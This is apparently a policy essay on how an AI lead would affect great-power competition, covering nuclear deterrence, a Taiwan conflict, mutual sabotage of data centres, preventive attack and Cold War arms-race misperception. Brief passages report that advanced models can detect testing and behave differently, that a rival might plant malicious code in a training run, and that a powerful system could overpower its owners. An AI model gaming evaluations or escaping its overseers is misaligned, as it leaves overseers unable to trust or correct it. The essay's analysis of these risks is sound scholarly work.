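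The newest study is Ruiz and Preble's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. It re-examines four crises that believers in superiority often cite: Cuba in 1962, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the India-Pakistan fighting at Kargil in 1999. Drawing on declassified documents and transcripts, Ruiz and Preble conclude that leaders found superiority irrelevant at best and otherwise a source of dangerous pressure. They recommend a force that can survive an attack and do unacceptable damage in return, and see no benefit in anything more.

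The Cuban missile crisis shows why the argument continues. The United States had seven or eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev withdrew his missiles. But President Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and he had overwhelming conventional forces around the island. Documents are good evidence of what frightened Kennedy, but weaker evidence of what Khrushchev would have done if the American arsenal had been smaller. None of the four crises ended with a nuclear power surrendering its weapons or its government, so even if Kroenig reads them correctly, the advantage they show falls well short of domination.

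### Taiwan

An AI leader's gains would probably be larger in conventional war. Fearon expects that the first countries to use AGI on the battlefield will be able to seize or hold marginal territory, as Azerbaijan did when drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But he guesses that AGI would help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground while better sensors track them.

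Taiwan is a hard case because China claims the island as its territory, and the United States arms Taiwan without saying whether it would fight to defend it. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so a war there could begin without an attack on a nuclear power's soil.

If the United States had the AI lead, it would be trying to deter an invasion of Taiwan, and the invaders would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of sea. Better sensors and cheap drones would help to find and sink their ships. In a war game published in 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies played out an invasion 24 times without nuclear weapons. China failed to take the island in most runs, but the United States and its allies typically lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. An AI lead could reduce those losses, which would make an American promise to fight more believable, but it would not make China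 drop its claim to Taiwan. Chinese leaders who thought they would lose power if defeated might raise the nuclear risk to get a ceasefire that let them stay in power, particularly if American missiles were hitting bases on the mainland.

China would have to do more with its lead, because it would need to land an army on Taiwan, supply it and keep American forces away. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of a war. Those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, though the United States could protect them better by spreading them out and moving them around. China could also blockade Taiwan, which imports nearly all its fuel, and force Washington to decide whether to shoot first. Taiwan probably matters more to Beijing than to Washington, so once Chinese troops were ashore, a contest over which side would accept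 more risk of nuclear war might well favour China.

An AI lead could therefore decide who controls Taiwan, but it would not let the United States or China control the other's government. A war over Taiwan could still change which country leads in AI, because the island makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, and the loss or destruction of its factories would badly damage the American position.

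### Secrets, supplies and third countries

*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out five mechanisms by which AGI could raise or lower American and Chinese power, and follows them through four phases. CNAS does not expect AGI to make either country dominant automatically. AGI could weaken a country whose government let AI replace workers too quickly, because that government might spend its new wealth on keeping order at home. It could also weaken a country that put AI into its command systems, because enemies might be able to infiltrate those systems.

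Better intelligence can win a bargain without any threat. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, American codebreakers read Japan's instructions to its delegates and learned that Japan would accept six tons of battleships for every ten American tons if it could not get seven. The American delegates held out for six and got it. An AI that could do this in every negotiation would be very valuable. In a crisis, it might reveal how much risk a rival would accept, but that knowledge would not make the rival accept less. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, treat a better understanding of rivals as one of three ways AI could shift power, along with changes in deterrence and in the resources a state needs. The former navy secretary Richard Danzig told them that the technology is no use to armed forces that cannot absorb it.

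Hacking works better for theft and sabotage than for coercion. To make a believable threat, an attacker has to show which systems it can break into, and the victim can then repair them. A leader in AI could instead steal designs, slow a factory or blind a radar without making any demands. Fearon thinks that if both sides had similar AI, constant intrusion might discourage war slightly, because no commander could be confident that a complicated operation would work. If the leader alone could clear intruders from its own networks and disable the enemy's, its conventional forces would gain a large advantage, at least in the short run. He does not know whether that is realistic.

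A leader could also pressure other countries by cutting off supplies it controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI and wants the United States to use its position to stay ahead. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that advice because it competes with Chinese developers. China has shown that it can retaliate with its own restrictions. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare-earth metals and magnets, which foreign makers of cars and weapons need. That autumn the United States suspended some of its own export restrictions in return for a one-year pause. Each cut-off also gives customers a reason to find another supplier, so the threat tends to weaken with use.

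Models can create the same kind of dependence. A ministry that relies on a model running in a foreign data centre could lose access overnight, whereas one that has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can keep using it even if Beijing objects. Publishing models gives China less power to cut users off but spreads its systems more widely. In another report, *Red Lines*, CNAS (2026) warns that the worldwide spread of Chinese models, and the Communist Party's use of them, threaten American security whichever country is ahead.

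These advantages would matter most in third countries. Few of them have nuclear weapons, and a leader could offer them cheap AI, factories and protection, or withhold all three. They could play the superpowers off against each other only while the leader's rival had something comparable to sell. A leader might end up with most of the world's governments on its side and only a handful of nuclear powers outside its control.

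### Domination by small steps

The leader could weaken a nuclear-armed rival through steps that are each too small to be worth a nuclear war. It could draw away the rival's allies one at a time, buy up its suppliers, steal its designs and push its ships out of one area of sea after another. After twenty years the rival might be isolated and dependent, without ever having had a good moment to threaten retaliation.

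Schelling illustrated this tactic of advancing in small steps with a child whose parents have forbidden it to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, until the parents are calling to it not to swim out of sight. China used the tactic in the South China Sea, where from late 2013 it built artificial islands on reefs and then put runways and missiles on them. The United States never thought the next step was worth a war. Western governments used it after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. They sent rocket launchers, then tanks, then fighter aircraft, and eventually let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia. Russia hinted at nuclear war throughout but never started one.

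Accumulation works against nuclear powers, but neither example comes close to domination. China gained a stronger position in disputed waters. Western weapons helped Ukraine survive but did not make Russia accept the West's terms. Western governments also moved slowly because they took the nuclear danger seriously, and Ukraine lost time as a result.

The risk accumulates along with the gains. If each step carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war, twenty steps would carry a chance of 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. A leader unwilling to accept that risk would have to take smaller steps or stop sooner. The rival can also add up the losses it expects, which gives it reason to refuse an early demand that it would accept if it were the last.

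To refuse, a rival needs a clear limit. Schelling observed that limits hold best where both sides can recognise them without discussion, such as a river, a border or the first use of a nuclear weapon. Much of what an AI leader might do has no such boundary. There is no obvious point at which hacking or the loss of trading partners becomes intolerable, and the rival may not notice some of its losses. It can still set clear limits on a few actions, such as attacks on its nuclear forces or their command systems, a blockade, or killings on its territory.

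A rival also needs responses short of all-out war. It could cut off a mineral, hack the leader in turn, seize something the leader values or put its forces on alert. Fearon's auction allows for small bids like these, which are more believable in a trade dispute than a threat to start a nuclear war that the rival would not survive.

A nuclear power should be able to stop a series of small losses before they reach its regime or arsenal if it has a clear red line, a range of responses and forces that survive. Small steps are most dangerous when they remove one of those protections. For example, sensors that the leading state placed at sea for an innocent purpose might later help it track the rival's submarines. The small steps would then lead to a disarming strike, and the leading state would still face the difficulty of finding and destroying every weapon.

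### Outgrowing or subverting a nuclear power

Economic growth might give the leader an advantage without provoking nuclear retaliation. In Davidson's scenario for Forethought, the leader could outgrow everyone else without breaking any international norm, though he sets aside whether others would use force to stop it. A RAND report describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which better AI, wider use and reinvestment reinforce each other until followers are unlikely ever to catch up. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the leaders' economies to be far ahead of the others within a decade.

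With an economy many times the size of its rival's, the leader could secure most of the gains already described, including winning over third countries. It could not use that wealth to make a state that could still retaliate obey, just as the United States has not been able to with North Korea. A rival shut out of a booming world economy would suffer badly, but it could still choose to remain independent. The leader's wealth would become decisive only if it paid for something like a defence good enough to make retaliation tolerable, or if the rival's own people stopped supporting their government.

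AI might help a state subvert a rival government through propaganda, bribery and blackmail. Nuclear threats are a poor answer to subversion. When Russia interfered in the 2016 American election, the United States expelled 35 Russian officials and imposed sanctions, and nobody suggested using nuclear weapons. But causing trouble in a country is much easier than controlling it. Fearon thinks it fanciful that an AI could quickly bring most people round to its owner's views, and expects more distrust and division instead. A divided country may govern itself badly and still keep its missiles ready, because that takes the loyalty of relatively few people. A government that thought foreign AI was about to bring it down would also see its vital interests at stake.

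The Soviet Union is the best evidence that a nuclear power can collapse without a war. It had around 30,000 warheads when it broke up in 1991, after years of falling behind the West economically and many of its citizens losing faith in the system. The weapons could not end shortages or keep Ukraine in the union. A country leading in AI could hope for China to collapse in the same way, and a wide enough gap in living standards might make that more likely.

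But the United States did not direct the Soviet collapse. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms were a major cause, and as late as August 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Ukrainians in Kyiv against "suicidal nationalism". Washington could not choose the successor governments or keep them friendly. Russia inherited the Soviet arsenal and within a generation was again refusing American demands.

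## How rivals could respond before a lead matures

An American lead in AI would take time to threaten the survival of Russia or China, and either could try to steal or copy the technology in the meantime. A government that expected to fall behind anyway might instead try to stop the leader by sabotage or force. Its decision would depend partly on whether the leader could promise anything that made waiting safe.

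### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys things both sides want to keep, so there is nearly always a settlement both would prefer. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach it. One of his answers is the commitment problem. Two states may agree today on terms that suit both, but if one of them is growing stronger, it will be able to demand more later, and no court can enforce the original terms. The declining state can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. This can happen even if neither side is mistaken or unusually aggressive.

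Robert Powell showed in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that the danger of war comes from large, rapid shifts in power. A rising state can use concessions to keep a declining state satisfied during a slow shift, but when the shift is fast, nothing it can concede now is worth as much as what the declining state is about to lose.

*Demonstrating Restraint* applies this reasoning to AI and finds two obstacles to a believable American promise. First, the penalty for breaking the promise would have to outweigh everything the United States could gain from a decisive advantage. A sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. Reputational damage might not matter much either. American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, and foreign governments usually punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate later, which would matter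 little to a state that no longer needed them. Second, intentions change. The president who makes the promise may not be the one who has to keep it, and power might change even the same president's aims.

### When prevention pays

A simple model shows how large the power shift must be before fighting early makes sense. Suppose two states compete for a stake worth 1 per period to whoever holds it. Each values the next period at a fraction d of the present one, so holding the stake forever is worth 1/(1 − d). The rising state would win a war with probability p1 now and p2 later, and the winner would keep the stake forever. A war would reduce the declining state's payoff by c.

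If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − p1)/(1 − d) − c. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it is the whole stake for the present period, which is worth 1. After that, the rising state need offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting later, or nothing if a later war would not be worth fighting. Prevention therefore pays when

(1 − p1)/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × max(0, (1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c).

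Suppose d is 0.9, which makes the whole stake worth 10, and the rising state's chance of victory goes from 0.3 to 0.9. For the declining state, fighting now is worth 7 − c, where c is its losses from the war. Waiting is worth 1 unless c is very small, so the declining state should attack if c is less than 6. If the rising state's chance went only from 0.3 to 0.35, the declining state should attack only if c were less than 1.5. If the chance did not change at all, a preventive attack would never be worthwhile.

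The zero in the formula means that the declining state can lose no more than the stake by waiting. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might fear much worse, such as foreign rule or the overthrow of its government. If it values that outcome at −20, waiting is worth 1 − 18, or −17, and the limit on the cost of war rises from 6 to 24. The state would then accept a war costing more than twice the original stake. The limit falls to 18 if the state would also be subjugated after losing the early war.

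Nuclear weapons make an all-out war far more harmful than any of these limits allows, but a limited attack might not lead to one. If a nuclear war would be a loss of 100 to the attacker on the same scale, and the attack otherwise did it little harm, the attacker could accept up to a 6 per cent chance of nuclear war in the first case and up to 24 per cent when it feared subjugation.

The model makes an attack on an AI project look more attractive than it is, because one victory in the model ends the contest permanently. A state that wrecked a data centre would gain only the time its rival took to replace it. The attacker might then have to strike again, risking war each time.

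### A proposal for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use this danger as a deterrent. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to give its owner a strategic monopoly. If every government knows this, none has much to gain from pursuing one. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and give rivals some view of what happens inside them.

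In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the forecast about ASI (artificial superintelligence) into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the same logic could apply with the roles reversed or with Russia in place of China.

| Claim | Probability | Some reasons for doubt |
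|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% | Chinese leaders may find the idea too speculative, or trust their nuclear deterrent |
| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | American hawks may prevail, or think China is bluffing |

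Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that threats or acts of sabotage would slow AI development in the way Hendrycks and his co-authors describe. Delaney's numbers are personal judgements, but they also imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks successfully and the United States does not back down. On these estimates, for every three cases in which mutual sabotage restrains the United States, there are two in which China does serious damage and the confrontation continues.

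### Seeing the project and recognising the threshold

A state cannot threaten a project at the right moment unless it can follow the project's progress. Large data centres are hard to hide because satellites can photograph them and they use a lot of electricity. It is much harder to see what the machines inside are doing, and a breakthrough in software might not need a new building. Delaney expects Chinese spies to follow American projects fairly well. He is less confident that Beijing would foresee the consequences of what the spies found, partly because influential figures in China are more likely than those in America to doubt that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence.

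The threat of sabotage works best if an intelligence explosion takes months or a few years. If AI went from the human level to superintelligence in days, China might notice too late. If the change took many years, China would probably stay close enough to the United States not to need sabotage.

China would also have to decide how much progress was too much. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that mutual sabotage lacks the clear red line that nuclear deterrence has. The obvious candidate is the point when AI systems take over the research that improves them, but companies hand over that work gradually, so a leader could advance in small steps that never gave its rival a good reason to act. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that the present version of the mutual sabotage proposal does not meet the standard conditions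 for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a believable threat.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal against its critics and argues that stabilising measures can make it work. Delaney sets out two answers that the proposal's defenders give on red lines. The first is that vague limits can still deter. NATO has not said exactly what a Russian drone or jet would have to do before a member shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no member would ever shoot. The second is that a state can reveal its limits gradually, by starting with a cyberattack and leaving time to negotiate before it escalates.

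These answers are somewhat persuasive, but the comparison with aircraft is weaker than it looks. NATO can see a Russian jet, warn it off and wait for the next one. A state that misjudged an AI project might have no second chance. A state that feared this would tend to act early, when it knew least about whether the project was dangerous.

### Reaching the data centres

The threat also depends on a rival being able to do serious damage. The largest training runs use a small number of enormous sites, which depend on power lines, cooling and fibre-optic cables. Delaney considers these sites fairly easy to sabotage. Data centres have already become targets in war. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed a chapter to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the size and variety of the American AI industry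 make it hard to attack effectively. Both may be right, because a saboteur could interrupt one training run without doing lasting harm to an industry with other sites, other companies and plenty of money.

The effect of an interruption depends on the size of the lead. The American lead was about half a year in 2026, so a six-month delay would bring China roughly level. Against a two-year lead, China would have to repeat the success several times while the United States was on its guard. The attack would also have to come before the dangerous system existed, because once a company has trained a model, it can store copies anywhere. Destroying the data centre would then neither bring the model back under anyone's control nor stop its owner from running it elsewhere.

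Planting a hidden flaw in a rival's AI might be more effective than a physical attack. If China inserted malicious code into an American training run, or merely claimed to have done so, the United States might not trust the resulting model with weapons or military networks, even if it were the best in the world.

Advice on protecting data centres depends on whether one wants sabotage to succeed. Delaney notes that someone who favoured mutual sabotage would leave security below the highest level, so that rivals could see what was happening and use hackers instead of missiles. By contrast, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter its rivals' AI capabilities, whoever is ahead. An American government is much more likely to take that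 advice. A president is very unlikely to ask companies to leave their most valuable property exposed to Chinese hackers, and the companies have their own reasons to refuse.

### Sabotage that leads to war

The mildest methods Delaney lists that China could use are cyberattacks and sabotage by hired criminals. The more severe ones are assassinations of researchers, then conventional missile strikes, and finally nuclear weapons, perhaps exploded high above the United States to burn out electronics across much of the country. He thinks each step up is much less likely than the one before.

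The milder methods are easier to hide, but hiding them weakens them as threats. If the United States did not know that China had caused a failure, or why, it would not learn what China was unwilling to tolerate. If it did know, it might retaliate. Mueller adds that attacks subtle enough to conceal may also do limited damage. Among the most severe methods, any missile flying from China to a data centre in Texas would look to American radar operators much like a nuclear one.

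Retaliation in kind might not deter such attacks. If each country destroyed the other's best AI project, the one behind in the race would be better off than before. Mueller compares this to giving up a rook to take a queen. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse than matching damage, but the rival might doubt that the leader would risk a war over a computer failure.

Escalation is not inevitable. Many Americans would prefer a deal over a war to dominate China, and a Chinese government frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI if the US limited its AI too. But a government under attack may find negotiating humiliating. Some analysts therefore reject threats of sabotage as a foundation for stability. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, for example, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

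### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman think the danger of attack undermines the whole case for racing. They accept, as advocates of a race must, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. On those assumptions, China would have as much reason to stop an American project as the United States has to start one.

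They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and each has a flaw. China might not have realised what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to hurry. The United States might conceal the project, but its power use, its suppliers and the movements of its researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back from war because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that the United States could not spare any time for safety.

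Better security does not make a lead safe from rivals. If foreign spies can get into the project, rivals will keep pace and the lead will disappear. If security keeps the spies out, rivals may turn to force, and a project that has moved everyone and everything to one guarded site will be easier to destroy.

A country that escaped war would face two more dangers. Katzke and Futerman argue that the rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave engineers very little time to learn how to control each new system, and that a system able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's army. Even if the engineers succeeded, the few people who commanded the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so a project meant to defend liberal democracy might make a coup much easier.

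The argument is strong against anyone who holds both assumptions, but the first way to avoid its conclusion is harder to rule out than the paper suggests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman would conclude that the United States has no reason to race. But an American who expected China to start later, or who simply wanted the advantage, might conclude that this is the best time to begin.

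### How much trust a state would need

Some people accept that a race is dangerous but regard it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs, which the table gives for one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
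|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so a state should hold back if q is greater than one-ninth, which requires very little trust. But this result depends on the value of 2 for winning alone, which reflects the paper's assumption that even the winner of a race would probably suffer. If winning alone were worth 9, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the state should race whatever it expected its rival to do, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

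Another example in the same paper shows how confident a government might need to be that its rival will hold back. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster. It also thinks that if it refrains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as the disaster. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too.

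A RAND study finds that the AI race could be a prisoner's dilemma, with each country afraid that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a similar analysis to dangers that all countries share, such as misuse or loss of control, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what leaders think the winner would get, and they cannot use game theory to find out what that is.

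Inspections could provide some of the missing trust, but experts disagree about whether they would work. Katzke and Futerman cite earlier research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, however, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" where neither condition holds, because checking the most capable models would expose commercial and military secrets. For now, Vaynman and Volpe's view fits the industry better, since the companies that openly pursue superintelligence often also sell AI for general use.

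### How likely an attack is

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash are less alarmed about preventive attack than either Hendrycks or Katzke. Their paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the conditions that would tempt a state to attack and applies them to the development of AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It rates an attack as relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent one. This is plausible because a state with AGI would know what it stood to lose, while a state that was behind would have to risk war based on a forecast.

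That finding points to a danger usually missing from the argument about stopping the leader. The leader might itself attack, perhaps by sabotaging a rival's data centres to keep its lead. If the rival had nuclear weapons, the leader would face the same risk of retaliation as any other attacker.

Mueller gives further reasons why China might leave American projects alone. China could let the United States reach AGI first, then steal what it needed and try to put the technology to better use. Its leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. And wars between great powers are easier to deter than small, deniable attacks, because governments can usually see that such wars would be ruinous.

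The history of nuclear weapons mostly supports him. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 and decided against it, even though China had not yet tested a bomb. Soviet officials considered an attack in 1969, when China had only a small arsenal, and they too held back. However, neither superpower thought China was about to take away its ability to retaliate. A government that did expect to lose its deterrent would be more desperate, perhaps closer to Japan in 1941, which Mueller cites as a state driven by desperation into a disastrous war.

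Leaders' beliefs about AI could therefore matter more than its actual capabilities. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, summarises the RAND work in the newsletter *Import AI 430* as showing that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Different assumptions about these beliefs also explain much of the gap between RAND and Katzke and Futerman. Katzke and Futerman start by assuming that governments expect a decisive advantage, while RAND allows that leaders may doubt it or be too unsure to act.

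Delaney's figures are higher partly because he counts a successful hack or a severed cable as well as a missile strike. His estimate that China would probably interfere if it feared losing its power is therefore compatible with a low probability of war. Covert sabotage combined with theft seems the most likely response to a maturing American lead. It might erase a six-month lead, though the United States has far more chips and could probably pull ahead again.

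## Whether perceived advantage drives arms competition

A Chinese government that expected an American breakthrough in AI might sabotage American data centres even if no breakthrough was coming. A state deciding whether to fight now or later can misjudge its chances in both cases. Beliefs affect what states do, but the claim that they drive arms competition can mean three different things.

Some think that a state arms because its rival has become more capable, and that its leaders' beliefs simply reflect that change. On this view, anyone who knew the capabilities could predict the arming without knowing what the leaders believed. Others think that leaders often misjudge a rival and that their mistakes change policy. Still others think that companies, armed forces and politicians spread whichever belief brings them money or votes.

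| Claim | Arming should follow | If leaders find they overestimated a rival | Estimates should differ between people with different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs pass on real capabilities | The rival's forces | Little changes, because large errors are rare | Information |
| Beliefs err, and the errors matter | Leaders' estimates, right or wrong | Arming slows | Prior beliefs |
| Interested parties shape beliefs | The influence of those who gain | Arming continues with a new justification | Interests |

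All three claims can be partly true of the same arms race. The best evidence comes from cases in which the truth, the estimates and what the estimators had an interest in claiming all differed.

### Jervis, Wohlforth and Glaser

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of how leaders make honest mistakes about their rivals in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Leaders fit new information to what they already believe. They overestimate how united and deliberate a rival's actions are, and they assume the rival knows they mean no harm. When the rival arms out of fear, they take this as proof of hostility, so two governments that want only safety can frighten each other into an arms race. But Jervis also recognized that some states are bent on conquest. Concessions to such a state may invite an attack, so a leader who misjudges a rival's motives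 can be too mild as well as too harsh.

In a 1978 article, Jervis argued that the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe, is most severe when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI makes offence and defence hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair or exploit them, and an outsider cannot tell which the owner intends. It is less clear whether AI makes attack easier, and Fearon guesses that it will favour defenders on the battlefield.

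William Wohlforth doubted that there was a single balance of power for leaders to perceive correctly. In *The Elusive Balance* (1993), he studied what Soviet and American leaders said about each other's strength during the Cold War. Only a war can really test the balance, so in peacetime each side can sincerely prefer the measure on which it does best. After 1945 Soviet leaders thought that the army that had beaten Germany entitled them to a large say in Europe, while Americans gave more weight to their economy and atomic bomb. Wohlforth found that tension rose when one side thought the balance had moved in its favour and the other would not grant it more influence. The Soviet economy was never much more than half the size of America's, so nobody could have predicted from output figures when Soviet leaders would grow more confident.

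Charles Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) asks what a sensible state should do, given its power, the difficulty of attack and defence, and what it knows about its rival's motives. Arming is sometimes sensible even for a state that wants only to be safe. It can also be reasonable for a state to arm because of a mistaken belief, if that belief was the best reading of the evidence at the time, and better information should then change the state's behaviour. Glaser accepts that states sometimes arm more than this reasoning can justify, and he attributes the excess to poor judgement or domestic politics.

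### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, American politicians and journalists began to warn of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The table compares the main American intelligence estimates with later accounts of what the Soviet Union had.

| Date of estimate | Estimated Soviet long-range missile force | Later accounts |
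|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | Possibly 100 missiles in 1960 | A handful |
| August 1958 | Possibly 500 missiles in 1961 or 1962 | A few dozen in late 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers at that time | About 4 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time | About 4 |

The 1958 estimate was badly wrong but not absurd. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, which had enough factories to build hundreds of missiles. The Soviets chose not to build that many because their first model was enormous, slow to fuel and expensive to base. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

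Interests also affected the estimates. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, usually gave the highest numbers, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower ones. The three services had much the same evidence, so differences in information cannot explain the pattern. Satellite photographs, which the United States first obtained in August 1960, gradually settled the argument. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, and by September it was clear that the United States was ahead.

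The American build-up continued anyway. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. If the mistaken estimate had been the only cause, the build-up should have slowed once the government knew it was wrong.

A state may build extra weapons as insurance against underestimating its rival. Suppose it wants to match its rival missile for missile, and each missile too few would hurt it nine times as much as each missile too many. It should build enough to have a 9/(9 + 1), or 90 per cent, chance of at least matching the rival. If it thinks the rival is equally likely to have any number between 100 and 500, it should build 460. If it could narrow the range to between 250 and 350, it should build only 340, although the average estimate is 300 in both cases. Uncertainty can therefore lead a state to build more missiles even when its average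 estimate is right.

Uncertainty about Soviet forces in 1961 cannot explain why the United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, because the same rule applied to the September estimate of 10 to 25 launchers gives only 24 missiles. The United States must have been insuring against what the Soviet Union might build later. McNamara gave this reason in a 1967 speech, explaining that the Soviet Union had been able to expand its force quickly and admitting that the United States would not have built so many weapons if it had known Soviet plans better.

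Insurance probably does not explain all of it. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam recounts that White House advisers told Kennedy 450 Minuteman missiles would do the same job as the 950 McNamara had requested. McNamara agreed, but said 950 was the smallest number he could safely take to Congress. The story is second-hand, but it fits the earlier disagreement between the armed services. If it is right, roughly half the planned Minuteman force had a political rather than a military purpose.

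The mistaken estimate made the American build-up urgent and won it public support. The government had a reason to continue because the Soviet potential was real, and domestic politics made the force larger than the government's own experts thought necessary. The Soviet Union then began a much larger build-up, which American analysts underestimated for several years, and overtook the United States in long-range land-based missiles around 1970.

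### Soviet fears of a first strike

In 1981 the Soviet KGB told its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in government offices and unusual efforts to collect blood. The KGB also used a computer model that rated Soviet strength against an American score fixed at 100. Its designers reportedly considered 60 the lowest safe rating, and by 1984 the Soviet rating had fallen to 45. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders put some of their aircraft in Eastern Europe on higher alert.

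It is still uncertain how frightened Soviet leaders were. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not think war was near. A presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and found that conclusion too complacent. In 2020, the historian Simon Miles argued that later writers had exaggerated the danger of Able Archer.

In "The MAD Who Wasn't There" (2017), Brendan Green and Austin Long found that Soviet officials seriously doubted whether their forces would survive an American strike, and that these doubts corresponded to real American capabilities, including submarine tracking and increasingly accurate missiles. The United States also had a secret programme, Canopy Wing, to disrupt Soviet command links, and a spy passed details of it to East Germany. This evidence complicates the view, found in many accounts, that the Soviet fear was a misperception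 because the United States had no intention of attacking.

The Soviet Union responded to these capabilities by putting missiles on trucks and trains and building a backup system for ordering retaliation. These measures were sensible because its forces were becoming more vulnerable. If Soviet leaders also thought in 1983 that an attack was imminent, they were wrong about American intentions. Leaders can therefore arm in response to both an accurate view of a rival's capabilities and a mistaken view of its intentions.

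### Why AI is harder to assess than missiles

American satellites settled the debate over the missile gap by counting launchers, but they cannot measure what an AI system can do. The closest equivalent to a launcher count is a measure of computing power. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how much AI output of a given quality a country can produce, and how long its government would need to redirect the computers that produce it in an emergency. Both measures would be useful, but two countries with the same chips can have very different software.

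Tests of the software itself can mislead. Some models solve a problem only when they have enough computing power to reason about it at length, so a test that uses too little may miss an important ability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that the most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently. It describes current assessments as imprecise and often wrong. Rival governments also have to rely mainly on the versions that companies release, and may never test the best ones.

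Some discoveries don't need a large facility. British intelligence worked out how to send coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept the method to itself for years before outsiders published their own version. An AI system could make a comparable discovery in a small data centre, with nothing visible to foreign satellites.

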